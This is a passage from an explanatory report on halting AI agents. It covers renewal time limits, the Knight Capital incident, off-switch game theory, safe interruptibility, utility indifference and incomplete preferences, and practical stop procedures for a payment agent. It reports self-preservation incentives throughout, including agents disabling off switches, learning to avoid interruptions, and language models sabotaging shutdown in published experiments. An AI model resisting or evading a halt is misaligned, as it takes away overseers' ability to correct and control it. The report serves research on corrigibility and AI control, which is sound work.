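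### Runs that end unless someone renews them

In most arrangements, a run continues until somebody halts it, even if the overseer is asleep or undecided. The alternative is to give each run a time limit, after which it ends unless someone decides to renew it. Whoever wants the run to continue must then give a reason, so the overseer no longer needs one to stop it. OpenAI's planned safeguard would do something similar after an unanswered alert, but a time limit works without an alert, so it offers some protection against a system that gives no warning signs.

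The idea appears in several proposals for controlling advanced AI. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom discussed safeguards for an AI that only answers questions, including resetting it between questions. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by the researcher davidad, sketches a larger plan with time limits at two levels. Top-level agents run for days, and then human operators decide whether to redeploy them. These agents pass most tasks to narrower agents with much shorter limits, and a top-level model decides whether to renew those. In 2024 davidad added a note that a later programme, Safeguarded AI, had largely replaced this draft.

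Eric Drexler argues that open-ended goals may motivate a system to make secret plans for gaining power, whereas bounded tasks come with limits on time and budget. Saklakov's formula gives some support for this, since a system with ten steps left had nothing to gain by taking control. But the argument works only if the system doesn't care what happens after its run. Bostrom describes a system that accepts shutdown because its successor will share its goals, and that system would be no less dangerous with a time limit.

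Training can also undermine the limit. If developers reward a system for what its later runs achieve, it may learn to do whatever gets it renewed. To prevent this, they would have to reward each run only for what happens before its renewal date.

Time limits also interrupt sound runs. If each review and restart takes half an hour, a six-hour limit uses about 8% of the time and a 24-hour limit about 2%. The loss is larger if the harness restores the run badly, or if the reviewer gives too much weight to recent progress. A reviewer could reasonably have refused to renew the late-breakthrough run described earlier an hour before its value jumped.

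Reviewers may also start renewing every run without looking, much as users may dismiss repeated false alarms, and then no one will actually have to justify continuing. One remedy is to ask for specific evidence at each renewal, such as a list of the permissions the agent has used and the programs it has left running. A known time limit also reveals when the inspection will happen, so it works best alongside random checks. The limit has to cover the agent's accounts and background programs too, or its work may continue after the run ends.

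### When halting helps an outside opponent

When a system is working against an outside opponent, people can be slow to halt it even after it has gone wrong, because halting it risks giving the opponent an advantage. The 2012 failure at the American stockbroker Knight Capital shows how costly that delay can be.

Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC, the US markets regulator, describes what happened in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). In late July, Knight installed new code on the servers that sent its orders to the exchanges, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted completed trades so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code without testing whether the function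 still worked.

On the morning of 1 August, the new software used a setting that activated the old function on the eighth server. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a related error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, the server began sending orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades covering 397 million shares.

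Senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account at the opening. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop orders, and the monitoring screen didn't display the limits. The technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This made the problem worse, because orders arriving at those servers then activated the old function too.

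Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the system ran. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first enforcement case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to the market (SEC, 2013).

Knight had no written procedure for responding to such an incident, and the SEC concluded that the firm's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting all eight servers would have interrupted customers' orders, but with Knight losing $10 million a minute, it would almost certainly have been better to disconnect first and look for the cause afterwards. Staff attempted a repair before they understood the fault, while the system was still trading, so their mistake took effect immediately. If the system had been disconnected, the same mistake would only have delayed the repair.

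When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion in shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion in shares it didn't own. Those positions could keep losing money with the software off. An earlier halt would have left smaller positions, but somebody would still have had to close them.

The comparison with a defending agent is only partial. Knight's system was doing most of the damage itself, and no attacker was waiting for it to stop. Suppose an agent is protecting a company's network. If it has gone wrong, it does 1,000 units of damage an hour and provides no protection. If it is sound, it prevents an attacker from doing 200 units of damage an hour. These invented numbers give very different rules in different circumstances:

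| Situation | Halt the agent when p is above |
|---|---|
| Quiet period, with a 5% chance that an attacker is active | 1% |
| Attack under way, no backup | 17% |
| Attack under way, backup prevents 80% of the attacker's damage | 3% |

During an attack, the company should tolerate much more doubt about its agent than usual. A faulty agent can therefore escape notice more easily, and an intruder who has taken over the agent has a reason to prolong the attack. The company can't solve this problem by choosing a better threshold, because any single threshold will be too high for quiet periods or too low for attacks.

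A backup helps more, whether it is a second agent from a different supplier, a team on call or a fixed set of network rules that stays in force when the agent stops. If the backup prevents most of the damage, the company can halt its agent almost as readily during an attack as at other times. The backup has to be independent of the agent, because an intruder who controls both loses nothing when the company switches between them. In Knight's case, the seven good servers might have been a backup if staff had known which one was faulty. Instead, the repair spread the fault to all eight.

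A defending agent may also leave the network with changes half made, much as Knight's router left the firm with unwanted shares. If someone halts the agent while it is moving users to new accounts, some users may be locked out and some old accounts may still be open to the intruder. A company can reduce this risk by having the agent make such changes in small steps, each of which leaves the network secure even if the next never happens. The company should also decide beforehand what continues during a halt. For example, existing blocks on hostile addresses can usually stay in place while the agent loses the power to make new changes.

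Runs that end by default need the same adjustment. If a defending agent's time limit expires at three in the morning during an attack, ending the run would help the intruder in the same way as a halt caused by a false alarm. Reaching the limit should instead transfer control to the backup and wake somebody up.

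## Whether a system will let itself be stopped

Switching from a defending agent to its backup is easiest if the agent doesn't interfere. The harness can usually force the switch, but an agent that found a way to reach the harness's controls could prevent it, so it matters whether the agent has a reason to look for one. In Saklakov's model, the system cares only about its own future reward, which gives it such a reason. Other researchers have tried to design systems without this reason, for example by making them pursue whatever the overseer wants or making them neutral about how long they run. All of these designs make the system somewhat less useful.

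### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied a system that wants what its overseer wants but isn't sure what that is. The system is considering a single action, whose value to the overseer is U. The overseer knows U but has no way to write it down for the system in advance. The system moves first and has three choices:

- **Act.** It bypasses the overseer and takes the action, which is worth U to both of them.
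- **Defer.** It announces the action and waits. The overseer either allows the action, which is again worth U, or switches the system off, which is worth 0.
- **Switch itself off.** This is also worth 0.

Suppose the system thinks the action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 units and a 20% chance of costing 30.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 80% × 10 − 20% × 30 | 2 |
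| Defer to a perfect overseer | 80% × 10 + 20% × 0 | 8 |
| Switch itself off | no action | 0 |

The system does best by deferring, because a perfect overseer switches it off only when the action would do harm. In general, writing E for an expected value,

oversight gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The gain here is 8 − 2, or 6 units. The formula has the same form as the one for the option value of a pause, because in both cases somebody learns the facts before choosing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative and is positive whenever the system assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome from the action.

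The system has to treat a halt as evidence about what the overseer wants. If the switch were triggered at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 1 unit and the system would do better to act. A system that is certain about its goal learns nothing from a halt, so it has no reason to accept one it considers a mistake.

Designers can give a system more reason to defer by making it less sure of itself, but too much uncertainty also makes it choose worse actions. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the system produced the most value when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified. The loss from extra uncertainty was greater when the system had more actions to choose from. A research agent made too uncertain might stop to ask about every experiment and also propose worse ones.

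The game also assumes that the system can learn what the overseer wants only by asking. Suppose instead that it could bypass the overseer and run its own test, which is right 95% of the time. Acting on that test would be worth 7.3 units, while deferring to an overseer who is right 90% of the time would be worth 6.6. The system would then do better to disable the switch and act on its test, even though it aims to serve the overseer's interests. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which matters more as systems get better at checking their own work.

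### Overseers who make mistakes

Suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

80% × (1 − e) × 10 − 20% × e × 30 = 8 − 14e

Acting is still worth 2, so a system that maximises this value stops deferring once e exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. This system therefore has no reason to bypass an overseer unless the overseer is little better than a coin toss.

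Different kinds of mistake have different effects, though. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017), the system can have any beliefs about the action and the overseer can make any pattern of errors. The best choice still depends on only five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good and when it is bad, and the overseer's chance of deciding correctly in each case. With f for the share of good actions that the overseer stops and m for the share of bad ones that the overseer allows, the example becomes

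value of deferring = 8(1 − f) − 6m

For this system, deferring is better than acting when 8f is less than 6(1 − m), where f is the share of good actions the overseer stops and m is the share of bad actions the overseer misses. Only false stops give the system a reason to bypass the overseer, because without oversight it would have taken the missed bad actions anyway. If the overseer catches 60% of bad actions, the system defers as long as the overseer stops fewer than 45% of good ones. Needless halts therefore weaken a well-meaning system's reason to accept the next halt, in addition to losing work.

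Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that overseers make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, which helps in the example because the bad outcome is three times as large as the good one. But they also point out that it would be irresponsible to give an off switch to a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, so some overseers should not have a switch at all.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a confident system can stop deferring to a person even when that person's answers are only slightly unreliable. In his example, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 units to her, with every value equally likely, so there is a 90% chance that she wants it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice is worth 40.5. If there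 is more than about a 1.2% chance that her answer is misleading, Rob does better to book without asking. Her answer might mislead him because she is misheard, or because she isn't honest with him or with herself.

One reply is that Rob is right not to ask, since he has little to learn and could be misled. Neth accepts this if Rob's confidence is justified. But the off-switch game was meant to help when designers can't specify what people want, and designers would instead have to specify the system's starting beliefs about what people want, which is presumably just as hard.

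The earlier example shows how much value a mistake in those beliefs could lose. Suppose the system thinks the action has a 99% chance of being good, when the true figure is still 80%. It will defer only if the overseer errs less than about 3% of the time. If the overseer errs 10% of the time, the system acts without asking and gets 2 units on average, although deferring would have been worth 6.6.

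Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. A system that defers has to do what the overseer decides, whereas one that only learns the overseer's decision can go ahead after a "no". In the original example, both systems behave alike if the overseer's error rate is below 43%, but above that, the system that only learns would ignore the answer. An overseer who sees a system ask for permission therefore can't tell whether it would accept a refusal.

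His second, more general objection is that a system may not try to learn at all. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but the proof applies only to agents that maximise expected value and are certain to update their beliefs correctly. Exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation, so a real system should allow for mistakes in its updating. Designers may also want a system that gives extra weight to the worst case, and such a system may avoid evidence that could mislead it.

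Neth's argument refutes the claim that an uncertain system will always defer. It doesn't show that failures to defer would be common, and Neth grants that systems might defer most of the time. But he argues that one failure may be enough to cause serious harm if the action is irreversible. He borrows Stuart Russell's example of a climate plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

### When the system knows more than the overseer

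An overseer may also be perfectly rational but lack information that the system has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that is about to run code to delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely.

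| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth 1 unit on average. If the assistant instead runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code, the average rises to 1.75 units. So under the best policy the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is rational and the two share the same interests. This is because older code has a positive expected value and the user doesn't know enough to approve it only when it is safe.

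This alone need not worry an overseer much, because both sides benefit. The more troubling result is that the obvious remedies can backfire. Giving the user more information, for example, can make the assistant ask less often. In a second example, the user at first sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, and the assistant always asks. When the user can see the full version number, the best policy is for the assistant to ask about only one of the two types of code, which raises the expected value from 1 to 1.33 units. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant less information, or letting it send the user more messages, can also reduce how often it asks.

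If the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, always asking is among the best policies. In the file example, it would then be worth 2 units, because the user could approve exactly the two good combinations. However, a long AI run contains far more information than a person can absorb before approving an action, so overseers of capable agents are likely to have only part of the relevant information. Requiring the agent to ask anyway may still be right, but in the file example without disclosure, it would lose 0.75 of the 1.75 units available.

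### Learning when to ask

The off-switch game covers one decision, but an agent on a long run makes thousands, and asking about all of them would use up the overseer's attention. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) let the agent and the human learn when oversight is worthwhile. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can change the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the human oversees in the same step.

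Their main guarantee is that if the agent gains by acting instead of asking at some step, the human doesn't lose by it. This holds when two conditions are met. Whenever either side improves its own prospects by changing its choices, a single shared score rises by the same amount, and the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides identical rewards. The guarantee is then obvious, because anything that helps the agent also helps the human.

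Small differences between the human's and the agent's rewards can add up over a long run. Suppose a reward one step later counts for 99% as much, and each side's reward differs from a shared reward by at most 0.01 units per step. A change that increases the agent's total reward could then reduce the human's by up to 4 units, which is 400 times the per-step limit.

Overman and Bayati tested the idea with two copies of a language model, one playing the agent and the other the human. The tasks involved tools such as email and smart locks, and some steps were risky because the user's instructions left out something important. Both copies lost reward for unsafe actions and for using oversight. After training, they were tested on 30 new scenarios. The agent asked the human in 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the copy playing the human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe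 ones.

These results show that models can learn to ask selectively if somebody has already decided which steps are dangerous. The simulated human didn't get tired or approve requests without reading them, and the experiment was designed so that a risky step stayed safe whenever the model asked and the human oversaw. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

Overman and Bayati also bound how much oversight can reduce performance. If each correction loses at most 0.1 units and each step's reward counts for 99% as much as the previous step's, the total loss over the run is at most 10 units. But this assumes that the human replaces a bad action with a reasonable one and the run continues. A shutdown that loses 50 units of future work would far exceed the 0.1-unit limit, and Overman and Bayati note that the bound covers shutdown only when shutting down is itself close to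 the best choice. The bound is therefore much more reassuring about routine approvals than about the hardest decisions on whether to halt a system.

### Learning from past interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid being stopped without understanding what an off switch is. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 units for sorting boxes indoors and 1 unit for carrying one in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting, and the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the more important job, even though people interrupted it only to keep it dry.

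A robot can also learn to seek interruptions. If the person who carried it inside always put it down beside a box that was easy to sort, the robot might start going out in the rain to be picked up.

Whether this happens depends on how the system learns. Two standard methods both keep an estimate of how much each action is worth in each situation, and update it after every step towards a target:

Q-learning: target = reward + γ × value of the best next action

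Sarsa: target = reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

As in Saklakov's model, γ is the weight given to a reward one step later. Suppose γ is 0.5, the robot has just earned 1 unit, and its best next action is worth 2, but a person interrupts it and forces it to take an action worth 1 instead. Q-learning updates towards 1 + 0.5 × 2, or 2, as though nobody had intervened. Sarsa updates towards 1 + 0.5 × 1, or 1.5, so it learns to place a lower value on going where people interrupt it.

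Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning still finds the behaviour that would be best without interruptions, whereas standard Sarsa may not. Sarsa needs only a small change to do the same. When somebody interrupts the robot, the modified version updates using an action the robot would have chosen itself, and ignores the one it was forced to take.

The proof makes some demanding assumptions: the designers must have got the reward right, and the system must keep trying every action in every situation indefinitely. A system that obeyed every interruption while learning might never explore the places where people always interrupt it, so the chance that it obeys a press of the button has to start below 100% and approach 100% only gradually. On one of the paper's schedules, with the most cautious setting, the system would still ignore about 7% of presses after a million steps. Faster schedules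 are possible, but an overseer of a dangerous system could hardly accept a button that sometimes doesn't work.

Safe interruptibility also makes a system less useful, because the system acts as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. The warehouse robot goes back to collecting boxes even if rain will cut short half of its trips and it would get more done indoors. An agent that people pause at 2 a.m. every day wouldn't save its work beforehand. Orseau and Armstrong suggest that scheduled interruptions like this may need a completely different solution, since people want the system to prepare for the pause without resisting it.

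"Safely Interruptible Agents" also leaves open whether designers can make every learning method safely interruptible. It lists methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly, without first estimating the value of each action, as an unclear case. Developers commonly train language models with methods of this kind, so the paper's result doesn't automatically carry over to today's agents. The result also doesn't cover an agent that has read about off switches and reasons about its own during a run.

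### Making the system indifferent

Another approach is to compensate an agent with a reward equal to what it would lose by being interrupted. Armstrong proposed this, and Soares and colleagues used the idea in their 2015 work on corrigibility. If an agent expects 100 units of reward from continuing and none from being shut down, it receives 100 units when somebody presses the button, so it has nothing to gain by preventing the press.

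Such an agent also has no reason to protect the button. If the button breaks and repairing it would take 1 unit of work, the agent is better off leaving it broken. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best Soares and colleagues could achieve was an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

Indifference also makes the agent plan badly. Suppose it can choose between a project worth 100 units if finished and nothing if halted, and a safer project worth 80 units either way. If there is a 90% chance of a halt, the first project is worth 10 units on average to the agent's owner. But the compensation makes a halted run worth as much to the agent as a finished one, so it compares 100 with 80 and chooses the first. The owner loses 70 units on average, and this loss grows as halts become more likely.

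The compensation also has to be exact. If the agent loses 100 units when it is halted but receives 105, it can gain 5 by getting somebody to press the button. If it receives 95, it has a reason to stop anyone from pressing it. Calculating the right amount means predicting what the rest of the run would have been worth, which overseers of open-ended research find difficult for the reasons discussed earlier.

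### Preferences that leave run length out

In *The shutdown problem* (2024), Thornley describes the wider difficulty of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

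An agent that can rank any two outcomes will prefer either being shut down early or continuing, unless it values them exactly equally. If it prefers one, it has a reason to make that outcome more likely. Designers might manage an exact tie, but any small change in the value of either outcome would break it.

Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. It would prefer a better ten-step run to a worse one, and likewise for twenty-step runs, but it would have no preference between a ten-step run and a twenty-step one. Philosophers call such preferences incomplete. This differs from indifference because the agent would still have no preference after a small improvement to one of the runs, whereas someone indifferent between two holidays would choose one if it became £1 cheaper.

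Suppose a run produces 4 units if it ends at step 10 and 9 units if it reaches step 20, and the two outcomes are equally likely. The agent could give up 1 unit to interfere with the button, which would raise the chance of the longer run to 90%.

| | If the run ends at step 10 | If it reaches step 20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |
| Interfere | 3 | 8 | 7.5 |

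An ordinary agent interferes with the shutdown button if doing so improves its average result across short and long runs. Thornley's agent would compare runs of the same length instead. Interfering makes both the short run and the long run worse, so it would leave the button alone. It could still do good work, because it would prefer 9 units to 8 in a long run.

If the early end in this example were a crash that the agent could prevent by spending 1 unit on a backup, the owner would want it to do so. An agent with these preferences would decline, for the same reason it declines to interfere with the button. Designers would have to handle crashes separately, for example by having the harness restart the agent, or accept less reliability. The protection also depends on the agent having to give something up to interfere. If it gave up nothing, it would have no preference against interfering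 and might do so by chance.

### Putting the off switch first

Designers could also rank the overseer's control above everything else, so that the agent considers its task only when choosing between plans that preserve that control equally well. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. Overman and Bayati cite a 2025 proposal by Nayebi that uses such an ordering to meet formal criteria for corrigibility without requiring the agent to be uncertain about what people want.

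A strict ordering removes the weakness that Neth identified, since a confident agent would still put the halt first. But it also means that nothing can outweigh even a trivial difference in control. Suppose one plan has a 0.10% chance of delaying a halt and produces 1,000 units of value, while another has a 0.09% chance and produces 1 unit. A strictly ordered agent chooses the second. Almost every useful action slightly changes how easily people can stop a system, so the agent might end up doing very little.

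Designers could treat all risks below some limit, say 0.1%, as equal. The agent would then choose the better plan, but it might take many risks that are each just below the limit, so the limit would have to apply to the whole run. Designers would also need to define control precisely enough for the agent to measure it, because an agent that measured it wrongly would put the wrong thing first.

A more extreme design is an agent whose goal is to be shut down. Wängberg and colleagues list this among the proposed solutions, citing a 2016 paper by Martin and colleagues. An agent powerful enough to do serious damage could presumably reach its own off switch, so this one would shut itself down as soon as it became that powerful.

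An agent that wants to be shut down would work only if its designers kept the switch out of its reach and offered shutdown as a reward for finishing. The design is therefore least useful for the most capable agents. The agent would also have a reason to provoke its overseer into halting it, perhaps by behaving dangerously, which violates Thornley's condition that an agent shouldn't try to get the switch pressed. A company might use this design for a narrow task in a well-sealed environment, but it would be a poor choice for a defending agent, since looking compromised might be the quickest way to get shut down.

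Wängberg and colleagues also mention agents that can't learn that people might halt them. Such agents would have no reason to resist, but they also couldn't save their work before a planned pause. The idea fits language models badly, because their training text contains many discussions of switching machines off.

### Whether today's models have a reason to resist

Most of these designs respond to an argument Stephen Omohundro made in 2008. Being switched off will usually prevent a system from achieving its goal, whatever that goal is, so the system has a reason to stay on. In Russell's version, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report an opposing view, that a machine will resist only if somebody programs it to preserve itself.

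The opposing view is too quick, because the argument needs no built-in wish to survive. But simply having a goal isn't enough to make a system resist. Several other things must also be true:

- The goal has to depend on what happens after the halt. An agent that cares only about its current answer has little to lose once it has given it.
- The system has to expect the halt to be bad for that goal. It may expect to resume later, or think that the overseer has spotted a real mistake.
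- It has to be able to interfere, and expect to gain more than interfering would cost.
- It has to pursue the goal consistently enough to work all this out and act on it.

The last condition is the least certain for current models. Neth assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems follow decision rules such as maximising expected value, but he notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. The proofs about ideal agents are therefore more useful for identifying incentives to avoid than for predicting what a particular model will do.

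In experiments that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues published in 2025, several language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown to finish a task. Critics attribute this to instructions that did not make clear whether finishing or shutting down came first. Clearer instructions did reduce the interference, but they did not end it in every model.

A model that interferes with being stopped keeps running when it should have stopped, whether it misunderstood its instructions or prefers to continue. The cause is disputed, but it matters to an overseer mainly for choosing a remedy, because clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding but might only hide a settled preference for continuing.

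Developers now give their models explicit rules about being stopped. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the models not to undermine legitimate human oversight, including decisions to pause them or shut them down. Claude may object openly or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it may not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown. Anthropic accepts that this could sometimes lead to a worse outcome than resisting, but asks for it because people can't yet verify whether a model's values and judgement are good enough to trust. OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for its models, also forbids them to pursue self-preservation or avoid shutdown as a goal in itself.

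Such a rule is closer to putting the off switch first than to the off-switch game, since the model is supposed to comply even when it is confident that the overseer is wrong. In the original example, this means accepting 8 − 14e units whatever the overseer's error rate, e. If the overseer decided by tossing a coin, the rule would yield 1 unit less than acting unchecked. If the overseer erred 10% of the time and the system was wrongly 99% sure of itself, the rule would yield 4.6 units more. An overseer who can't tell whether a system's confidence is justified should usually prefer the rule.

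The numbers would be less favourable if halting were dangerous, as it can be when an agent is defending a network. The model should then be free to warn the overseer about what it will leave unfinished, as long as the warning doesn't delay the halt.

A written rule also doesn't show that the trained model follows it. Developers can test this by pausing models during ordinary work and checking whether they stop and later resume without trying to influence the next pause. The tests should include nearly finished tasks, where a model with a goal of completing its work would have the strongest reason to resist. Even a model that passes every test might comply only while it is weak, so the overseer still needs a way to halt it without its cooperation.

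## Carrying out a halt and deciding who may order it

Even when a halt doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, someone has to choose where in the system to apply it. The best place depends on what the agent has already started.

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. At two o'clock the agent submits a £20,000 payment to the bank, which will release it at five. It also starts two helper agents and gives each a list of invoices to pay. Ten minutes later an employee discovers that the account number for the £20,000 payment came from a forged email, and she wants to stop everything.

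### Following the halt through the system

| Where the halt acts | What stops | What can keep going | Needs the model's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction telling the model to stop | Whatever the model agrees to stop | Everything else | Yes |
| The servers that run the model | New output from the model | Instructions the harness already has, and the £20,000 payment | No |
| The harness | New actions by this agent | Commands already running, the helpers, and the payment | No |
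| The helpers' harnesses | New actions by those helpers | Any helper nobody has found, and the payment | No |
| The agents' bank login | New payments by every agent using it | The agents' other work, and the payment | No |
| The bank | The payment, if the bank hasn't released it | All the agents | No |
| The computing hardware | Every program on that machine | Programs on other machines, and the payment | No |

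Only the bank can stop the £20,000 transfer. Perez, who maps a similar set of points, stresses that halting an agentic system from inside does not undo what it has already done outside. He suggests that the law should require a delay before some actions become final, such as a hold on a transfer before it settles. Here the three-hour delay before the bank releases the money protects the company better than any switch on the agent.

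Telling the model to stop is the least reliable way to halt it. Perez reports that Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and that some models sabotaged the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly told to allow it. Moving that instruction into the system prompt, which takes priority over anything a user types, made most models more likely to resist.

Revoking the bank login is usually the best first step. If each helper pays an invoice every two minutes, 30 more payments would go out during a half-hour search for the helpers, whereas revoking a shared login blocks all the payments at once. But some services keep accepting a session that is already open, so the employee has to check that the payments have stopped. She also needs her own login, because if the agent holds the only one, revoking it removes the quickest way to cancel the £20,000 payment.

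Cutting the power to a server stops programs that nobody knew were running on it, but it can also corrupt the logs that show which payments went out. Several proposals, including James Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), would build a halt into the processors themselves. In related designs that Perez describes, a chip works only while its manufacturer or a regulator keeps renewing its authorisation. Withholding authorisation might help against a model that has escaped its developer's control, but it would stop far more than is needed to deal with a forged invoice.

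For the forged invoice, a sensible order would be:

1. Revoke the agents' bank login.
2. Ask the bank to cancel the £20,000 and list every other payment the agents have requested.
3. Stop the helpers and the main harness.
4. Copy the logs before turning off any server.

If two people are available, they can do the first two steps at the same time. The bank must also check that the caller is authorized to cancel payments, or a fraudster could use the same procedure to block legitimate ones.

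No single company controls all these points. The employee's firm usually controls the harness and the login, but another company may run the model, and a third may own the servers. When security companies and internet registries worked together against the 2008 Conficker computer worm, they relied on volunteers. One participant later said the group couldn't force anyone to act, because volunteers would simply quit. A company that depends on several suppliers should therefore agree with them beforehand on who will do what during a halt.

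### Three ways to stop a machine

Industrial engineers have long distinguished between stopping a machine quickly and stopping it in good order. The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. It wasn't written for AI agents, but each category has a rough equivalent:

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once. For an agent, this means killing the harness and revoking its permissions, even in the middle of an action.
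- **Category 1** brings the machine to a stop under control and then cuts the power. The harness would refuse new actions, finish or cancel the current one, record the result, and only then shut down.
- **Category 2** also stops the machine under control but leaves the power on. This resembles a pause in which the agent's programs and connections stay open, ready to continue.

An abrupt stop can be less safe than a gradual one. Perez notes that Washington's escalators stopped gradually in ordinary use, over about 60 inches (1.5 metres), because an immediate stop can throw riders forward. If an agent is moving customer records between databases, an immediate (category 0) stop might leave half of them in each place.

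But a controlled stop gives the system more time to act, which is a problem if the overseer distrusts it. A machine uses that time only to brake, but a misbehaving agent left to clean up after itself could use it to do more harm. The harness should therefore do the cleanup by following fixed instructions, such as checking the status of each payment with the bank, without consulting the model.

An overseer can also use different stop categories for different parts of the same system. In the invoice case, the bank login needs a category 0 stop because each further payment could lose money. The harness can have a category 1 stop because spending another minute saving its records does no harm once it can't pay anyone.

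### Reaching a safe state and staying there

An escalator is normally safe once it stands still, but a chemical plant may not be, because its materials may still be reacting or under pressure. Engineers therefore define the plant's safe state in advance and the order of steps to reach it. When a sensor reading passes a set limit, an automatic safety system moves the valves in that order. Plants are also commonly designed to move towards the safe state if they lose power or the control signal, so a broken control doesn't leave them running.

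These systems still depend on people understanding what is happening. In 2014 alarms sounded at a DuPont plant in La Porte, Texas, but staff blamed the high pressure on a familiar problem with condensed water. The cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. Attackers can also target the safety system itself. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware built to reprogram the safety controllers, and Perez says they discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. An AI agent that can edit the software used to halt it poses a similar danger.

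A stopped system also has to stay safe. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The hand brakes could not hold the train alone, so it also relied on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down as railway instructions directed. The air brakes then lost pressure, the train rolled into the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

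Halting an agent can remove a support in the same way. For example, a defending agent may have to renew a temporary block on an attacker's address every hour, and the block will lapse if the agent stops. Whoever plans the halt needs to know what depends on the agent continuing to run, as well as what the agent is doing.

For the payment agent, a reasonable definition of a safe state would be:

- No agent or scheduled program can start a new payment.
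- An employee has checked every earlier request with the bank and cancelled the bad ones where possible.
- The company has copied the logs to a place the agents can't reach.
- Staff have taken over payments that can't wait, such as wages.

By this definition, the system isn't yet in a safe state when the harness stops, and reaching one may take hours.

### Why agents are harder to stop than machines

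Perez distinguishes four paradigms of interruption, the first two of which are the escalator and the chemical plant. An escalator needs only a simple stop, which anyone present can trigger because the danger is visible and stopping is usually safe. A chemical plant needs a sequenced shutdown by trained staff.

A railway needs a networked stop because the next train can hit one that has halted. In 1898 London's Metropolitan Railway told the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and place small explosive charges on the rail to warn the next driver. If the driver heard an explosion and then received no signal, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal.

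Pulling a modern passenger alarm between stations alerts the driver but doesn't stop the train, because passengers can get out more safely at a platform. At Holland Park in London in 2013, passengers in a smoke-filled carriage pulled the alarm and saw no response, so about 13 of them climbed out onto the track. People who ask for a halt need to hear that somebody has received the request, or they may do something more dangerous.

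Agentic AI combines these difficulties and adds the possibility that the system will work against the halt. A company may need to stop several services in the right order while its agent looks for another route. Perez sets out six ways in which a stop can fail:

- **Speed.** An agent sells a portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations, and reversing the trades is slow and costly.
- **Access.** A connected oven overheats while the only person at home is a child with no account, and the system has no manual switch.
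- **Aftermath.** An agent diverts power from the desalination plants that supply a country's water. Halting the agent doesn't bring the plants back, and people have no other supply for days.
- **Evidence and resistance.** A system gets around the safeguards on a dangerous capability, the proof that would justify a halt becomes harder to find, and the system resists.
- **Gradual drift.** An assistant moves away from its task in small steps, none of which justifies a halt alone.
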